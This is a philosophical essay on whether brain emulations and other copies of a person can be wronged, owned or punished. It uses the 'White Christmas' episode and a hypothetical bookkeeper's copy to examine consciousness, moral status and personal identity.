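# Copying a person for servitude or punishment: the ethics of owning and punishing a simulated self

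## The cases to be judged and the questions to ask of them

Suppose a machine could record whatever in a person's brain makes her think and act as she does, and a second being built from that record woke with her memories, character and plans for the afternoon. The person recorded is the original, and the being that wakes is the copy. Nobody has made such a copy, but philosophers have imagined them for decades, mostly to work out what makes someone the same person over time. A copy would also raise practical questions. May its maker put it to work? Can anyone own it? If the original committed a crime, does the copy deserve punishment for it? The answers depend on older debates in moral philosophy about personal identity, the ethics of bringing people into existence, slavery, and desert (what a person ought to receive because of what they did).

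### Two copies in "White Christmas"

"White Christmas", an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*, depicts both service and punishment. Charlie Brooker wrote it, and Channel 4 broadcast it in December 2014. In its near future, technicians can use an implant to extract a complete copy of someone's mind and keep it in an egg-shaped device called a "cookie".

Greta, who is particular about her toast, orders a copy of herself to run her house. The copy wakes believing it is Greta. Matt Trent, who trains such copies, explains its duties, and it refuses. He then speeds up the copy's world so that it experiences six months in seconds, with nothing to do and nobody to talk to. When he returns, it begs for work. From then on it sets the floor temperature and makes the toast, and the real Greta gives it no further thought.

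The other copy is of Joe Potter, who killed his former fiancée's father and left a small girl alone in the house. She went out to find help and froze to death. The police put Joe's copy in a simulated cabin with Matt, who gets it to confess after what the copy experiences as five years. The real Joe goes to prison because of the confession, and his copy stays in the cabin. An officer sets it to live 1,000 years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day, with one Christmas song on repeat. When he offers to switch the copy off, his colleague tells him to leave it on for Christmas.

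Caemeron Crain, in an essay for the site TV Obsessive, finds the officer's act odd because its only motive can be pleasure in the thought of the copy suffering, yet it also seems to require believing that the copy does not count. Greta's use of her copy involves a milder version of this tension. Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) notes that the copy suits the job because it knows exactly how Greta likes everything. But it also inherited her objection to spending her life making toast for someone else. Joe calls this slavery, and Matt answers that most people would not mind. Crain thinks Matt is probably right about most people, and that Joe is right about the morality if the copy is the kind of being that can be wronged.

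Someone judging a real case could not be sure that the copying worked or that the copy suffered, whereas a scriptwriter can decide both. They would also have to judge separately several wrongs that the episode presents together: solitary confinement, forced labour, a term with no end, and cruelty for fun.

### Three things that people call copies

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. In *Can software suffer?* (2014), Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, describes making one by scanning a brain in detail, building a software model of its physiology, and running the model. The model's internal causal structure should then be essentially the same as the brain's, and this is the most important condition. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from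 mere simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal workings. Its example of mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the language model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

A physical duplicate is a living, molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, made from new matter. Philosophers imagine a machine called a teletransporter that builds one. In the usual story the machine destroys the original, but it could also spare the original and leave two people. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, observes that the duplicate keeps the original's physical organisation, whereas an emulation keeps only the functional organisation, in a different material. The duplicate is therefore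 a useful check on judgements about emulations. Someone who is sure that no computer could feel anything can dismiss concerns about an emulation for that reason, but not concerns about a duplicate with a living brain. If they would object to locking the duplicate in an office for a year, they disagree with the emulation's defenders about consciousness, not about servitude.

A digital twin is an AI system that imitates someone using their records, without scanning or modeling their brain. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines the twin's task as answering new questions as a particular person would, and treats every twin as lossy because no set of inputs captures a whole person. Measurements of this loss vary considerably. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins made from interviews and surveys that matched people's answers to an American social survey 86%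 as often as those people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a much weaker result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the person and the twin in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' averaged about 0.20. On an accuracy scale where random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748, and the same model with no information about anybody scored 0.734.

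Part of the disagreement comes from which measure researchers use. A twin can score well on accuracy by giving the answers that most people give, but this doesn't help its score when researchers measure whether it tells one person from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with personality. In that study, models read a person's social-media posts and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models did better with people of moderate temperament than with people at the extremes. The models were GPT-4 and several open ones, all old by late 2026, so newer systems may well do better.

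Better imitation would not make the twin a copy of the person, just as a flawless impressionist of you would not remember your childhood. The distinction might blur in an extreme case that Chalmers considers, where an AI is capable enough to reconstruct something close to the original's functional organisation from scans, recordings and writings. But the twins that researchers have tested work from questionnaires, interviews and posts.

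The most advanced brain emulations are of flies, and even those are incomplete. In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest whole-brain wiring map to date, of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons and, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. In March the company Eon Systems had announced a model of over 125,000 fly neurons driving a simulated body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, nonetheless insists that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strengths, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. In humans,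 the largest volume mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Max Schons, one of that group, expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, and the Allen Institute, whose staff contributed to the 2025 report, gives a similar estimate. Mapping of this kind also requires slicing the brain after death, so copying a person who stays alive would need a scanner that nobody has built.

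### Five terms

Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed the twin, Chalmers would survive, so he and the twin are two people.

Psychological continuity is a looser relation, made of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. A woman of eighty has forgotten her first day at school, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she still remembered that day. The chain connects her to the child she was, even though no single memory links them directly.

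Such chains can branch. In fission, one person divides into two or more people, each continuous with the first. In the standard example, surgeons put each half of one brain into a separate body, and both halves go on working. The two patients cannot both be numerically identical to the original person, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are plainly two people. Whether a scan that leaves the original unharmed also counts as fission depends on one's theory of identity.

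Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren, quoted in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), wrote that if a thing has moral status, "we may not treat it in just any way we please". A desk, in Crain's example, has no moral status. Someone who gouges a neighbour's desk harms it, but the person they wrong is the neighbour.

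Servitude means having to work for someone else with no effective right to refuse or leave. A live-in cook whose employer has locked away her passport and the front-door key is in servitude even if the wages are good and the family is kind, while a badly paid cook who can quit is not. The word "effective" matters for copies because a copy that runs on its employer's computer could have every right on paper and still have no way to leave.

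### Ana and her copy

Ana is a bookkeeper. On 1 March a clinic scans her brain without harming her, and she goes home. The clinic then starts a brain emulation made from the scan, and it wakes believing that it is Ana. It remembers lying down in the scanner and what she planned to cook that evening. It also remembers arranging all this in February and assuming that somebody else would wake up to do the bookkeeping. A technician tells it to do Ana's accounts for one year, after which the clinic will delete it.

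The year is subjective time, meaning time as the copy experiences it. The emulation runs at ten times normal speed, so its 365 days take 36.5 calendar days, and the deletion falls in the first week of April. Joe's copy runs much faster, at 1,000 years a minute, or about 526 million times normal speed. But even at ten times normal speed, Ana's copy lives through eighty hours while she sleeps for eight. If it decides at her bedtime that it wants to stop, it must wait more than three days of its own time before she can hear of it. The two also diverge, meaning that the difference between them grows over time. By April the copy has done a year of work that Ana knows nothing about and has missed five weeks of her ordinary life.

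The case leaves out most of what makes "White Christmas" hard to watch. Nobody torments Ana's copy, it does the same work Ana does every day, and its term has an end. If something is still wrong with the arrangement, the wrong must be in making the copy for this purpose, giving it no way to refuse, or deleting it. We can then change one feature at a time and see whether the verdict changes. If the worker is a physical duplicate, doubts about machine consciousness no longer apply. If it is a digital twin trained on Ana's ledgers and emails, the arrangement looks like a subscription to accounting software. Supposing that the copy loves the work, or that Ana never agreed to the scan, tests other parts of the judgement.

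In one variant, Ana stole money from a client in January. The theft came before the scan, so the copy remembers taking the money and why, although it did not exist until March. If Ana had instead stolen the money in mid-March, after the scan, the copy would not remember it.

### The questions, and why their order matters

Chalmers, writing as someone wondering whether to be emulated, asks first whether the emulation will be conscious and then whether it will be him. Anyone deciding what may be done to Ana's copy should start in the same place, by asking whether the copy is someone who can be wronged. If it isn't, the remaining questions don't apply. The clinic ran a program for five weeks and closed it. The program had no consent to give, deleting it did it no harm, and a prison sentence for the January theft would punish no one. Only other people could have been wronged, such as Ana, if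 the clinic had kept her scan without asking, or the client who is still missing the money.

The question of a copy's moral status should come before the question of whether it is the same person as the original. People who decide that a copy isn't really Ana can easily conclude that it doesn't matter what happens to it. That doesn't follow, because Ana's neighbours aren't Ana either, and what happens to them matters. The *Ethics Framework* from the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, lists personal identity ahead of moral status.

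If the copy can be wronged, it matters a great deal who the copy is. Ana is free to set herself a year of dull work, and perhaps she has done no more than that if the copy is Ana, but if it is someone else, she has set the work for another person. Consent depends on this too, because Ana agreed in February, and her agreement can hardly bind the copy in the ordinary way unless it was also the copy's own.

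Even if the copy is a separate person who never agreed to the arrangement, its maker can defend it in two ways. The maker can say that the copy would not exist otherwise, and that a year of bookkeeping may be better than no life at all. Or the maker may have adjusted the copy so that it is glad to serve. Both defenses need an answer before anyone can say whether a copy can be property, because an owner claims the power to command, sell and destroy, and we may already have concluded by then that nobody can have those powers over a copy.

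Punishment comes last because it presupposes the most. To punish Ana's copy for the January theft, a court would need the copy to be someone who can undergo punishment. It would also need a reason to hold the copy answerable for an act from before the copy existed, and that reason would depend on how the copy is related to Ana. It is harder still to decide whether a state may use a copy to carry out a sentence at high speed, or threaten someone with what it will do to their copy, because the person the state means to punish or frighten may not be the one who suffers.

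None of this requires a certain answer to the first question, which we may never have. Someone who thinks it merely possible that Ana's copy can be wronged still has to work out what would wrong it, and then decide how much risk of wronging it to accept in exchange for a year's bookkeeping.

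## Is the copy someone who can be wronged?

Suppose that halfway through its year, Ana's copy tells the technician that it is sick of ledgers. He would take this as a complaint if Ana said it. If he ignores it from the copy, he probably thinks the copy has no experiences, or in philosophers' terms, that it lacks phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to be bored or to have toothache.

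No instrument detects consciousness, and Chalmers points out that even a complete physical description of a mouse would not tell us whether it feels like anything to be one. Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, meaning which states cause which others, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists. Nobody can explain how neurons give rise to experience, or how silicon could, so he sees no reason to favour neurons. He also has an argument meant to support functionalism directly.

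### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Imagine a tiny machine attaches itself to one neuron in Ana's brain, records how the neuron responds to its inputs, and takes its place, sending the same signals to the neighbouring cells. Other machines then replace the remaining neurons one by one. Some months later, no neurons remain, and a computer does everything Ana's brain used to do.

The argument depends on a computer being able to reproduce whatever the parts of a brain do. If some part works in a way that no computer can calculate, the replacement fails, and so does the argument. If the assumption holds, Ana behaves exactly as she would have without the replacement. She still says that she is conscious, and she need not notice any change. Her experience must then have vanished suddenly, faded gradually, or stayed throughout.

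If Ana's experience vanished all at once, one replacement took her from a full mental life to none. Chalmers asks us to redo that replacement in ten smaller steps. Her experience either fades over the ten steps or vanishes at one of them, and if it vanishes, we can divide that step again. If it still vanishes at one step each time we divide, everything Ana feels would eventually have to depend on a speck smaller than a neuron, which is very hard to believe.

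If her experience faded, Ana would partway through see only in black and white, but she would still describe the red of a tomato correctly and believe that nothing had changed. She would be reasoning normally and yet be wildly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that her experience lasts to the end.

The clinic made Ana's copy from a scan, without replacing anything, but the argument still applies because a good enough emulation has the same causal organisation as the fully replaced brain. Chalmers calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", a property that any two systems share if they share that organisation. He grants that many properties are not invariant in this way. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, for example, though a simulated computer is a computer. The argument does not depend on his theory of consciousness. Brian Tomasik,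 in Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, disagrees sharply with him about what consciousness is but still thinks the replacement case works.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey in which experts gave a median probability of 90% that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The most common answer was 100%, and the reasons people offered included brain emulation and gradual replacement. But someone could give that answer and still doubt that the clinic's emulation has subjective experience, because the scan may have missed something that matters.

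### The case for biology

Chomanski (2022) reports in *Sims and Vulnerability* an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may arise from the way the brain converts information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms, and that neurons' particular hardware may be essential to it. A device that only matched the timing of a neuron's signals would leave this out. If so, the people building emulations would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than they plan to, perhaps below the level of the neuron.

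This reply also weakens the argument about fading. Ana's reports stay the same during the replacement because the engineers chose parts that would preserve them. She would say that the tomato looks red whether or not it still did, so her saying it is no evidence either way. Chalmers therefore has to rely on the claim that a clear-headed person is unlikely to be so wrong about her own experience. People are seldom that wrong in ordinary life, but everyone we know of has a brain made of neurons, and a biological theorist can say that the neurons are the reason.

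Padraic Gidney, in the honours thesis *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, examines three reasons Chalmers has given for ruling out such errors and finds none convincing. Gidney also explains why experiments may not help. We usually judge whether an animal is conscious by its behaviour and by how closely its nervous system resembles ours. These two kinds of evidence agree for birds, arguably conflict for fish, and conflict badly for emulations, which behave like humans but have no neurons. To decide which kind to trust, we would need a conscious being that showed only one of them, but we can't identify such a being as conscious without having already decided which kind to trust.

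Gidney concludes that we may never know. I think that conclusion favors Chalmers's opponents too much, because they have shown that the middle stage of the replacement is possible but have given little reason to think it would happen. Someone could reasonably put the chance that Ana's copy is conscious well above or well below one half.

A few philosophers think that a being without experiences could still have moral status. Peter Carruthers, whom Gidney discusses, imagines a man called Phenumb who pursues projects but feels no satisfaction when they succeed and no frustration when they fail. If Phenumb begs for help with something he cannot finish alone, Carruthers thinks we should feel some impulse to help, because his aims are being thwarted. Ana's copy has aims in this sense. Gidney replies that if two beings differed only in that one had experiences, we would owe that one much more.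 That seems right, but we might still owe the other something.

### Why being a copy is not enough of a difference

Suppose the copy does have experiences like Ana's. The technician might still say that it is only software, that it is six months old, or that the clinic made it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue against this kind of remark in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Their first premise is that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Their second is that there could be artificial beings that don't differ from humans in any relevant way. It follows that some possible artificial beings deserve the same moral consideration as humans.

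Under this argument, the technician must name a difference that matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social properties can matter directly. Psychological properties are how a being thinks and what it feels, and social ones are relationships such as being someone's parent or fellow citizen. On their view, having a body or running on a computer matters only if it affects these properties. They say that all the well-known modern secular theories of moral status fit this restriction, whether they emphasise reason or the capacity for pain. They also mention "White Christmas" among the stories that lead viewers to the same conclusion.

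Schwitzgebel (2023), answering criticism from the philosopher David Gunkel, says that we can call a difference irrelevant to moral status without knowing what moral status rests on. People can be sure that skin colour does not ground moral status without agreeing on what does. The same seems true of having come from a scanner. If Ana learned tomorrow that she was the emulation and that the original had gone home in March, her headache would matter just as much as it did before.

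The argument's conclusion concerns only some possible artificial beings, and the argument cannot show that Ana's copy is one of them. Consciousness is a psychological property, so a technician who thinks the copy feels nothing has named a relevant difference between it and Ana. Whether the technician is right is the question on which Chalmers and the biologists disagree. The argument does rule out a position that might otherwise tempt a clinic, that the copy feels boredom and dread as Ana does but its feelings count for less.

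### A thousand copies and a ten percent chance

The clinic has to decide what to do before anyone settles the theory of consciousness. In a 2014 article on the ethics of brain emulations, Sandberg recommends the "principle of assuming the most". Gizmodo reported from one of his talks that he thinks it best to assume an emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original. Someone who follows this advice would treat Ana's copy as they would treat Ana.

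Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 copies and gives each a 10% chance of being conscious. The expected number of conscious copies is 100, but two very different situations fit that figure. In the first, emulation works in principle, and each scan has an independent 10% chance of being good enough. The number of conscious copies will then almost certainly lie between 70 and 130, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 10<sup>46</sup>. In the second, the scans are all equally good, and the doubt is whether any computer can be conscious. There is then a 90% chance that none of the copies is conscious and a 10% chance that all of them are. The real uncertainty is mostly of the second kind, so the clinic would probably be wronging no one but might be wronging a thousand people at once.

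Now suppose the clinic can spare either the 1,000 copies or 300 human employees a month of the same misery. If it goes by the expected number of people, it counts the copies as 100 and helps the humans, but if it takes Sandberg's principle literally, it counts them as 1,000 and helps them instead. I think it should go by the expected number, because the literal reading ignores the 90% chance that helping the copies would be wasted. Schwitzgebel (2023) describes the general problem in *The Full Rights Dilemma*. If we treat doubtful cases as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for nothing, but if we don't, we may terribly wrong beings who are persons.

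The disagreement disappears when precaution takes little effort. The officer in "White Christmas" could spare Joe's copy more than a million years of the same song by pressing a switch before going home. Even a chance much smaller than 10% that the copy is conscious would be enough reason to press it. Gidney thinks that precaution is useful mainly in such cases, where it rules out the worst options. It would not help an employer decide how much leisure an emulation should get for each hour of work, because an artificially high probability of consciousness would distort that calculation.

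Gidney also compares emulations to comatose patients from before brain scans could show whether such patients had any inner life. Hospitals kept them alive but, on his account, mostly gave them no painkillers, and took them off life support once recovery seemed impossible. He offers this as accepted practice under uncertainty. The example is weaker support than he needs, because a doctor who learned that such a patient had been awake and in pain would probably wish the hospital had been more cautious, at least by giving painkillers.

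Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that designers avoid the dilemma by not creating beings whose moral status is unclear. This would rule out Ana's copy for now. If Gidney is right that the answer to that question can't be discovered, the recommendation would permanently rule out every human emulation, including those that dying people might want for themselves.

A more general objection is to multiplying the chance that a copy is conscious by the number of copies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), imagines a far future with trillions of emulated brains. If each of a trillion had a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious brains would still be 1,000. Someone who acted on that figure would sacrifice the interests of 900 people who certainly exist, while being nearly sure that the sacrifice helped nobody.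 The figure also depends on a probability that no one can estimate. No one can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet choosing between them changes the total a thousandfold.

Ignoring small chances altogether can mean ignoring a large one. Suppose the clinic ignores anything below 1%, and each of its 1,000 copies has an independent 0.5% chance of being conscious. It may then ignore every copy, although the chance that at least one of them is conscious is over 99%. A sensible cutoff would have to apply to the clinic's whole policy, and philosophers have no agreed way of setting it. But 10% is not a tiny probability on anybody's view, and surgeons would not operate without anaesthetic on someone who had that chance of feeling the knife.

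### One sufferer or two?

That calculation counted a thousand copies as a thousand possible sufferers. That may be too many if the copies are identical and have exactly the same experiences.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2019) considers this question in *Replication Ethics* by imagining Alice, a young woman dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Scientists can scan her and let her live on as an emulation in a rich simulated world, sealed off from ours. They can also run the same life *N* times. Each run is deterministic and uses the same stored list of random numbers, so all the runs are identical. Alternatively, they can give one emulated life to each of *N* different dying people. Kent assumes for the sake of argument that the emulations are conscious and that all the lives are equally good.

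If each run counts, and one life has value *V*, then running Alice's life *N* times and running *N* different people's lives once each are both worth *N* × *V*. One scan is cheaper than many, so the scientists should probably run Alice over and over. Few people will like this conclusion. Kent uses "replication futility" for the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing, and "replication inferiority" for the milder view that it adds less than running someone else's.

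One can accept that Alice's identical runs are separate lives and still call them futile, on the grounds that repeating a life does no further good, for her or for the universe. One can also call them futile by denying that they are separate. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may make no difference to what experiences there are. Kent adds that the machines are hard to count. If every wire in a computer were split lengthwise, it would be unclear whether one computation was running or two. So the theory that makes some functionalists confident that Alice's emulation is conscious also gives them a reason to count her identical runs as one.

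Kent defends the milder view partly on grounds of fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice a thousand lives while others get none. He also finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less interesting, and less good to have made, than one with a billion different people. He would be glad to be promised an extra year as an emulation, but he would feel "at best muted" gratitude on hearing that a duplicate of that year would also run elsewhere.

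These are reasons about good lives, and they carry over badly to suffering. Nobody thinks a billion torments would be better if they were more varied. Suppose a second officer starts an exact duplicate of Joe's copy in the cabin, with the same song playing. If the duplicate adds no suffering, then switching off one of the two relieves nobody while the other is running. And if repetition over time also adds nothing, then once the first run has ended, anyone may start it again without doing wrong. I find that very hard to believe of a being that is begging somebody to stop the music. This doesn't refute the view that the two runs produce only one set of experiences, because if that view is right, only one being is begging. Someone unsure which view is right could give the second run less weight, but has no good reason to give it none.

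An employer will rarely have to settle whether identical copies count separately. Two copies of Ana doing the same bookkeeping would produce the same accounts, so anyone who pays for a second copy will give it different work. If one gets a bakery's receipts and the other a dentist's, their experiences will differ by lunchtime. Kent thinks the extra value of a second life should grow gradually as the two lives become less alike. If a single pixel in one Alice's visual field briefly changed shade, it would be strange for her life suddenly to count in full when it had counted for nothing before. But after a subjective year with different clients, mistakes and private jokes, two copies of Ana differ by far more than a pixel, and both have to count.

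The dispute would still matter in a few unusual arrangements. A cautious clinic might run the same copy on three machines in step, so that two could correct an error in the third. It might also replay a recorded week exactly to find the source of a mistake. The clinic cannot know whether the three machines would triple a bad week for the copy, or whether the replay would repeat it, so it would do well to make sure the copy doesn't have one.

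Having duplicates affects the ethics of deleting a copy differently from the ethics of hurting it. Sandberg, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, imagines an emulation that dies doing something dangerous and restarts from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup. He calls this a partial death, and it does seem less bad than an ordinary one. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly suggest that if one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, the loss seems smaller than the death of someone unique. Aaronson would feel the full revulsion at deleting an emulated brain only if it were the last copy. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), however, mentions supporters of emulation who think that every branch is immediately a distinct person, and that ending it is a death.

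A copy's pain is just as bad while it lasts whether the copy has five backups or none. Having backups or a living original also doesn't excuse the clinic's plan to delete Ana's copy. Ana is alive and the March scan may still be on a disk, but neither has the copy's memories of the year it has lived, and deletion would destroy the only record of that year.

### Partial copies and digital twins

A clinic could also make a partial copy. If it left out Ana's memories from before 2020, the copy might be less like Ana, but it could be just as bored and frightened as she can, and people with amnesia do not lose their moral status. Leaving out the systems that produce pain and distress would matter more, because moral status may depend on them. An emulation of one patch of visual cortex need not have Ana's moral status at all, because Sandberg's principle compares an emulated system with its original,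 and here the original is a piece of brain that nobody thinks is a person by itself.

A low-resolution copy is harder to judge. The replacement argument covers only parts that do everything the old parts did. If the clinic's model of each neuron is crude, Chalmers's objection to fading no longer applies, since the copy may behave differently from Ana and its experience may be thinner. Gidney notes that even a good emulation would match the brain only above the level of the neuron. But a few odd gaps in the copy's behaviour would not show that it felt nothing, just as the gaps left by a stroke do not show that a patient feels nothing.

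A digital twin (also called a digital duplicate or digital doppelgänger by some philosophers) that is trained on Ana's emails has none of the organisation of her brain, so the replacement argument gives no reason to think that it is conscious. Its remarks are also weaker evidence of consciousness than the emulation's, because it predicts what Ana would write, while the emulation's words come from a process modelled on the one that produces hers. The twin might write that it is bored, but it would produce the same sentence if its designers had asked for a convincing portrait of somebody who gets bored.

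Some functionalists might attribute a mind to anything that answered every possible question exactly as Ana would, however it worked inside, but many would want to know how it produced the answers. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested were nowhere near such an exact match anyway.

A twin may still have moral status, but its resemblance to Ana can't be the source of that status. The same language model might imitate Ana in the morning and her dentist in the afternoon. If the model can suffer, it can suffer in either role, and people should judge it as they would any other AI system. A twin most obviously puts Ana herself at risk. She may object to an employer using her emails to imitate her, whoever ends up owning the result.

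Members of the public seem to draw a similar distinction. For the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked a nationally representative sample of 1,232 Americans in late 2021 how much moral concern they had for different kinds of AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.33, compared with 2.46 for AI characters in video games. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in the main 2023 survey of 1,169 American adults, brain copies scored 3.43, the highest of eleven kinds of AI.

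The rise of 0.10 is too small to rely on. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked two samples of Americans the 2024 questions, and average moral concern for AI was 2.94 in one and 2.51 in the other. The difference between kinds of AI in 2021 was much larger, but the average for a brain copy was only a little above the midpoint, which hardly suggests that people regard it as a fellow human.

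When asked about AI in general, about 76% of the 2021 respondents agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from retaliatory punishment, and 82% that they should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain. But 80% agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, and only 37% supported legal rights for sentient ones. If people feel the same way about brain copies, more of them would object to what the officer does to Joe's copy than to what Greta does to hers.

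## Is using your copy a way of using yourself?

The officer torments a copy of somebody else, whereas Greta uses a copy of Greta. Someone might excuse her on that ground. If the copy is only her, then what she does with it is her own affair, just as it would be if she got up early and made the toast herself. Ana could defend her year of bookkeeping in the same way:

1. The copy is me.
2. What I do to myself wrongs nobody.
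3. So I wrong nobody by making my copy serve me.

People who discuss emulation online sometimes talk as if they accept this. In one forum thread, a participant was willing to inflict horrific suffering on a million of their own forks (copies that branch off from a running emulation) if a single fork got a moderate benefit. Another thought that forks with slightly different experiences would still be mostly one person. The first participant's willingness probably had little to do with identity, since they also saw slavery mainly as a waste of human resources. Ana's argument, however, depends entirely on identity. It works only if both premises are true and "me" in the first means the same as "myself" in the second.

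### A copy whose original is still alive

Cleeveley (2024) considers animalism and Lockeanism probably the most influential theories of personal identity. Animalists hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. On this view, Ana is the organism that walked home from the clinic. Her copy is a different being, and remains one after its year of ledgers. On 2 March it is about ten subjective days old, with memories of a childhood it never lived through. A physical duplicate would at least be a human animal, but a different one from Ana.

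In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) uses "somaticism" for any view on which a person must keep the same body to survive, and he tells two stories against it. In the first, you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours. Aliens offer to build a duplicate of you without the faulty arteries, but only if just one of the two bodies lives on. Most of the people Walker has asked would choose the duplicate. In the second, aliens turn out to have been replacing everyone's body every night to protect us from radiation, and hardly anyone would conclude that they had existed only since last night. Both stories make it harder to tie a person to a particular body, but in both, the old body is gone by the time anyone asks who the new one is. Ana's original body is still at home, so a bodily theorist can point to it and say that Ana is there.

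Lockeans, named after the philosopher John Locke, hold that a person lasts through psychological continuity. Their view seems more favorable to Ana, because the copy woke with all her memories and plans, but continuity alone can't make the copy her. Ana has those memories and plans too, so both of them would be the woman who lay down in the scanner. That is impossible for the same reason that the two patients who each get half a brain can't both be the original person.

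Lockeans usually avoid this result by adding a rule against branching. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* write the rule as PI = R + U, where personal identity (PI) is relation R plus uniqueness (U). Relation R consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and continuity means chains of these links. Uniqueness means that only one later person stands in relation R to the earlier one.

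Taken strictly, this rule implies that Ana went out of existence when the clinic started the emulation, even if she had already left and noticed nothing. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, describes a more careful version, on which continuity is enough unless there is an equally good candidate. Ana still has the brain that went into the scanner, which seems to make her the better candidate. On either version the copy isn't Ana on 2 March, and nothing that happens during its year of work can make them one person.

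The copy itself may find this hard to accept. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes Bob, a scanned man whose duplicate is exactly as convinced as he is of being the person who lived Bob's life. On the paper's account, the straightforward description is still that one person existed before the scan and two exist after it, differing in location immediately and usually in character soon afterwards.

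If Ana had died in the scanner, the copy would have no rival claimant to being Ana, and many Lockeans would say that Ana had woken up inside a computer. Specialists disagree even about this case. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* surveyed 22 practitioners who work on preserving people for future revival. They thought emulation was the revival method most likely to come first, but they were divided over whether it would really revive anyone. If it would, the first premise is true, but there is no original Ana left for the copy to work for. Only the copy could say "it is only me", and if she decided to do bookkeeping, she would be choosing her own work.

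### Two people from the start

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to preserve the link between identity and psychological continuity when a person divides. On his view, the two people who exist after the division also existed before it, sharing a body and a stream of thought until they separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* compares them to two roads that coincide before they part.

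If scanning counts as fission, the woman who lay down in the scanner was two women, one of whom went home while the other woke at the clinic. The copy lived through the childhood it remembers and has as good a claim to that past as Ana has. The two women shared everything until 1 March, and by April their separation has lasted five weeks for one and a year for the other. On this view, the first premise is false, and the copy's life did not begin with Ana's order.

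Noonan also holds that before a division, neither person can single herself out in thought. Each can think only in the plural, as in "some of us will do this" or "all of us will do that." So a woman planning the arrangement in February could not truly think "I will do a year's work and have my evenings free," only that one of them would do the work and the other would have the evenings.

Noonan uses this point to answer an objection from the philosopher Jacob Ross. In Ross's example, a patient called Clive has a choice between two operations. One person emerges from the first and suffers ten years of torture. Two people emerge from the second, and a coin toss decides which suffers for ten years and which for nine. If Clive has an even chance of being either, he can expect 9.5 years of torture from the second operation and ten from the first. Self-interest would then favour the second, though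 all it does is add another victim. Ross thinks Lewis's view leads to this absurd advice.

Noonan replies that nobody in the second case can make that calculation. Two people are already present, and both know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. Neither can wonder which of the two she will be. If he is right, Ana cannot treat the scan as a gamble that gives her an even chance of waking up at home and is worth taking on average.

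Many philosophers find Lewis's way of counting hard to believe, as Noonan acknowledges. It implies that the number of people in the room on 1 March depends on what a technician did afterwards, because only one woman would have lain down in the scanner if the clinic had lost the scan before anyone used it. But rejecting the view for this reason does not help establish the first premise.

### The same type of person, or as good as the same person

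Walker tries to preserve part of the idea that a copy is you. He starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" is one type, but a printed page contains about twenty tokens of it. Similarly, two paperbacks of *Hamlet* are two tokens of one play. Walker thinks that a duplicate of a person is likewise a new token of the same person-type. If the original survives, she is identical with her earlier self in both type and token, while the duplicate is identical with her in type only.

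So on 2 March Ana and her copy are two tokens that have barely begun to differ. Their relation is less clear after the copy has lived a subjective year. Walker argues about the moment when duplicates wake, before their experiences separate, and a copy with a year of its own memories is more like a revised edition.

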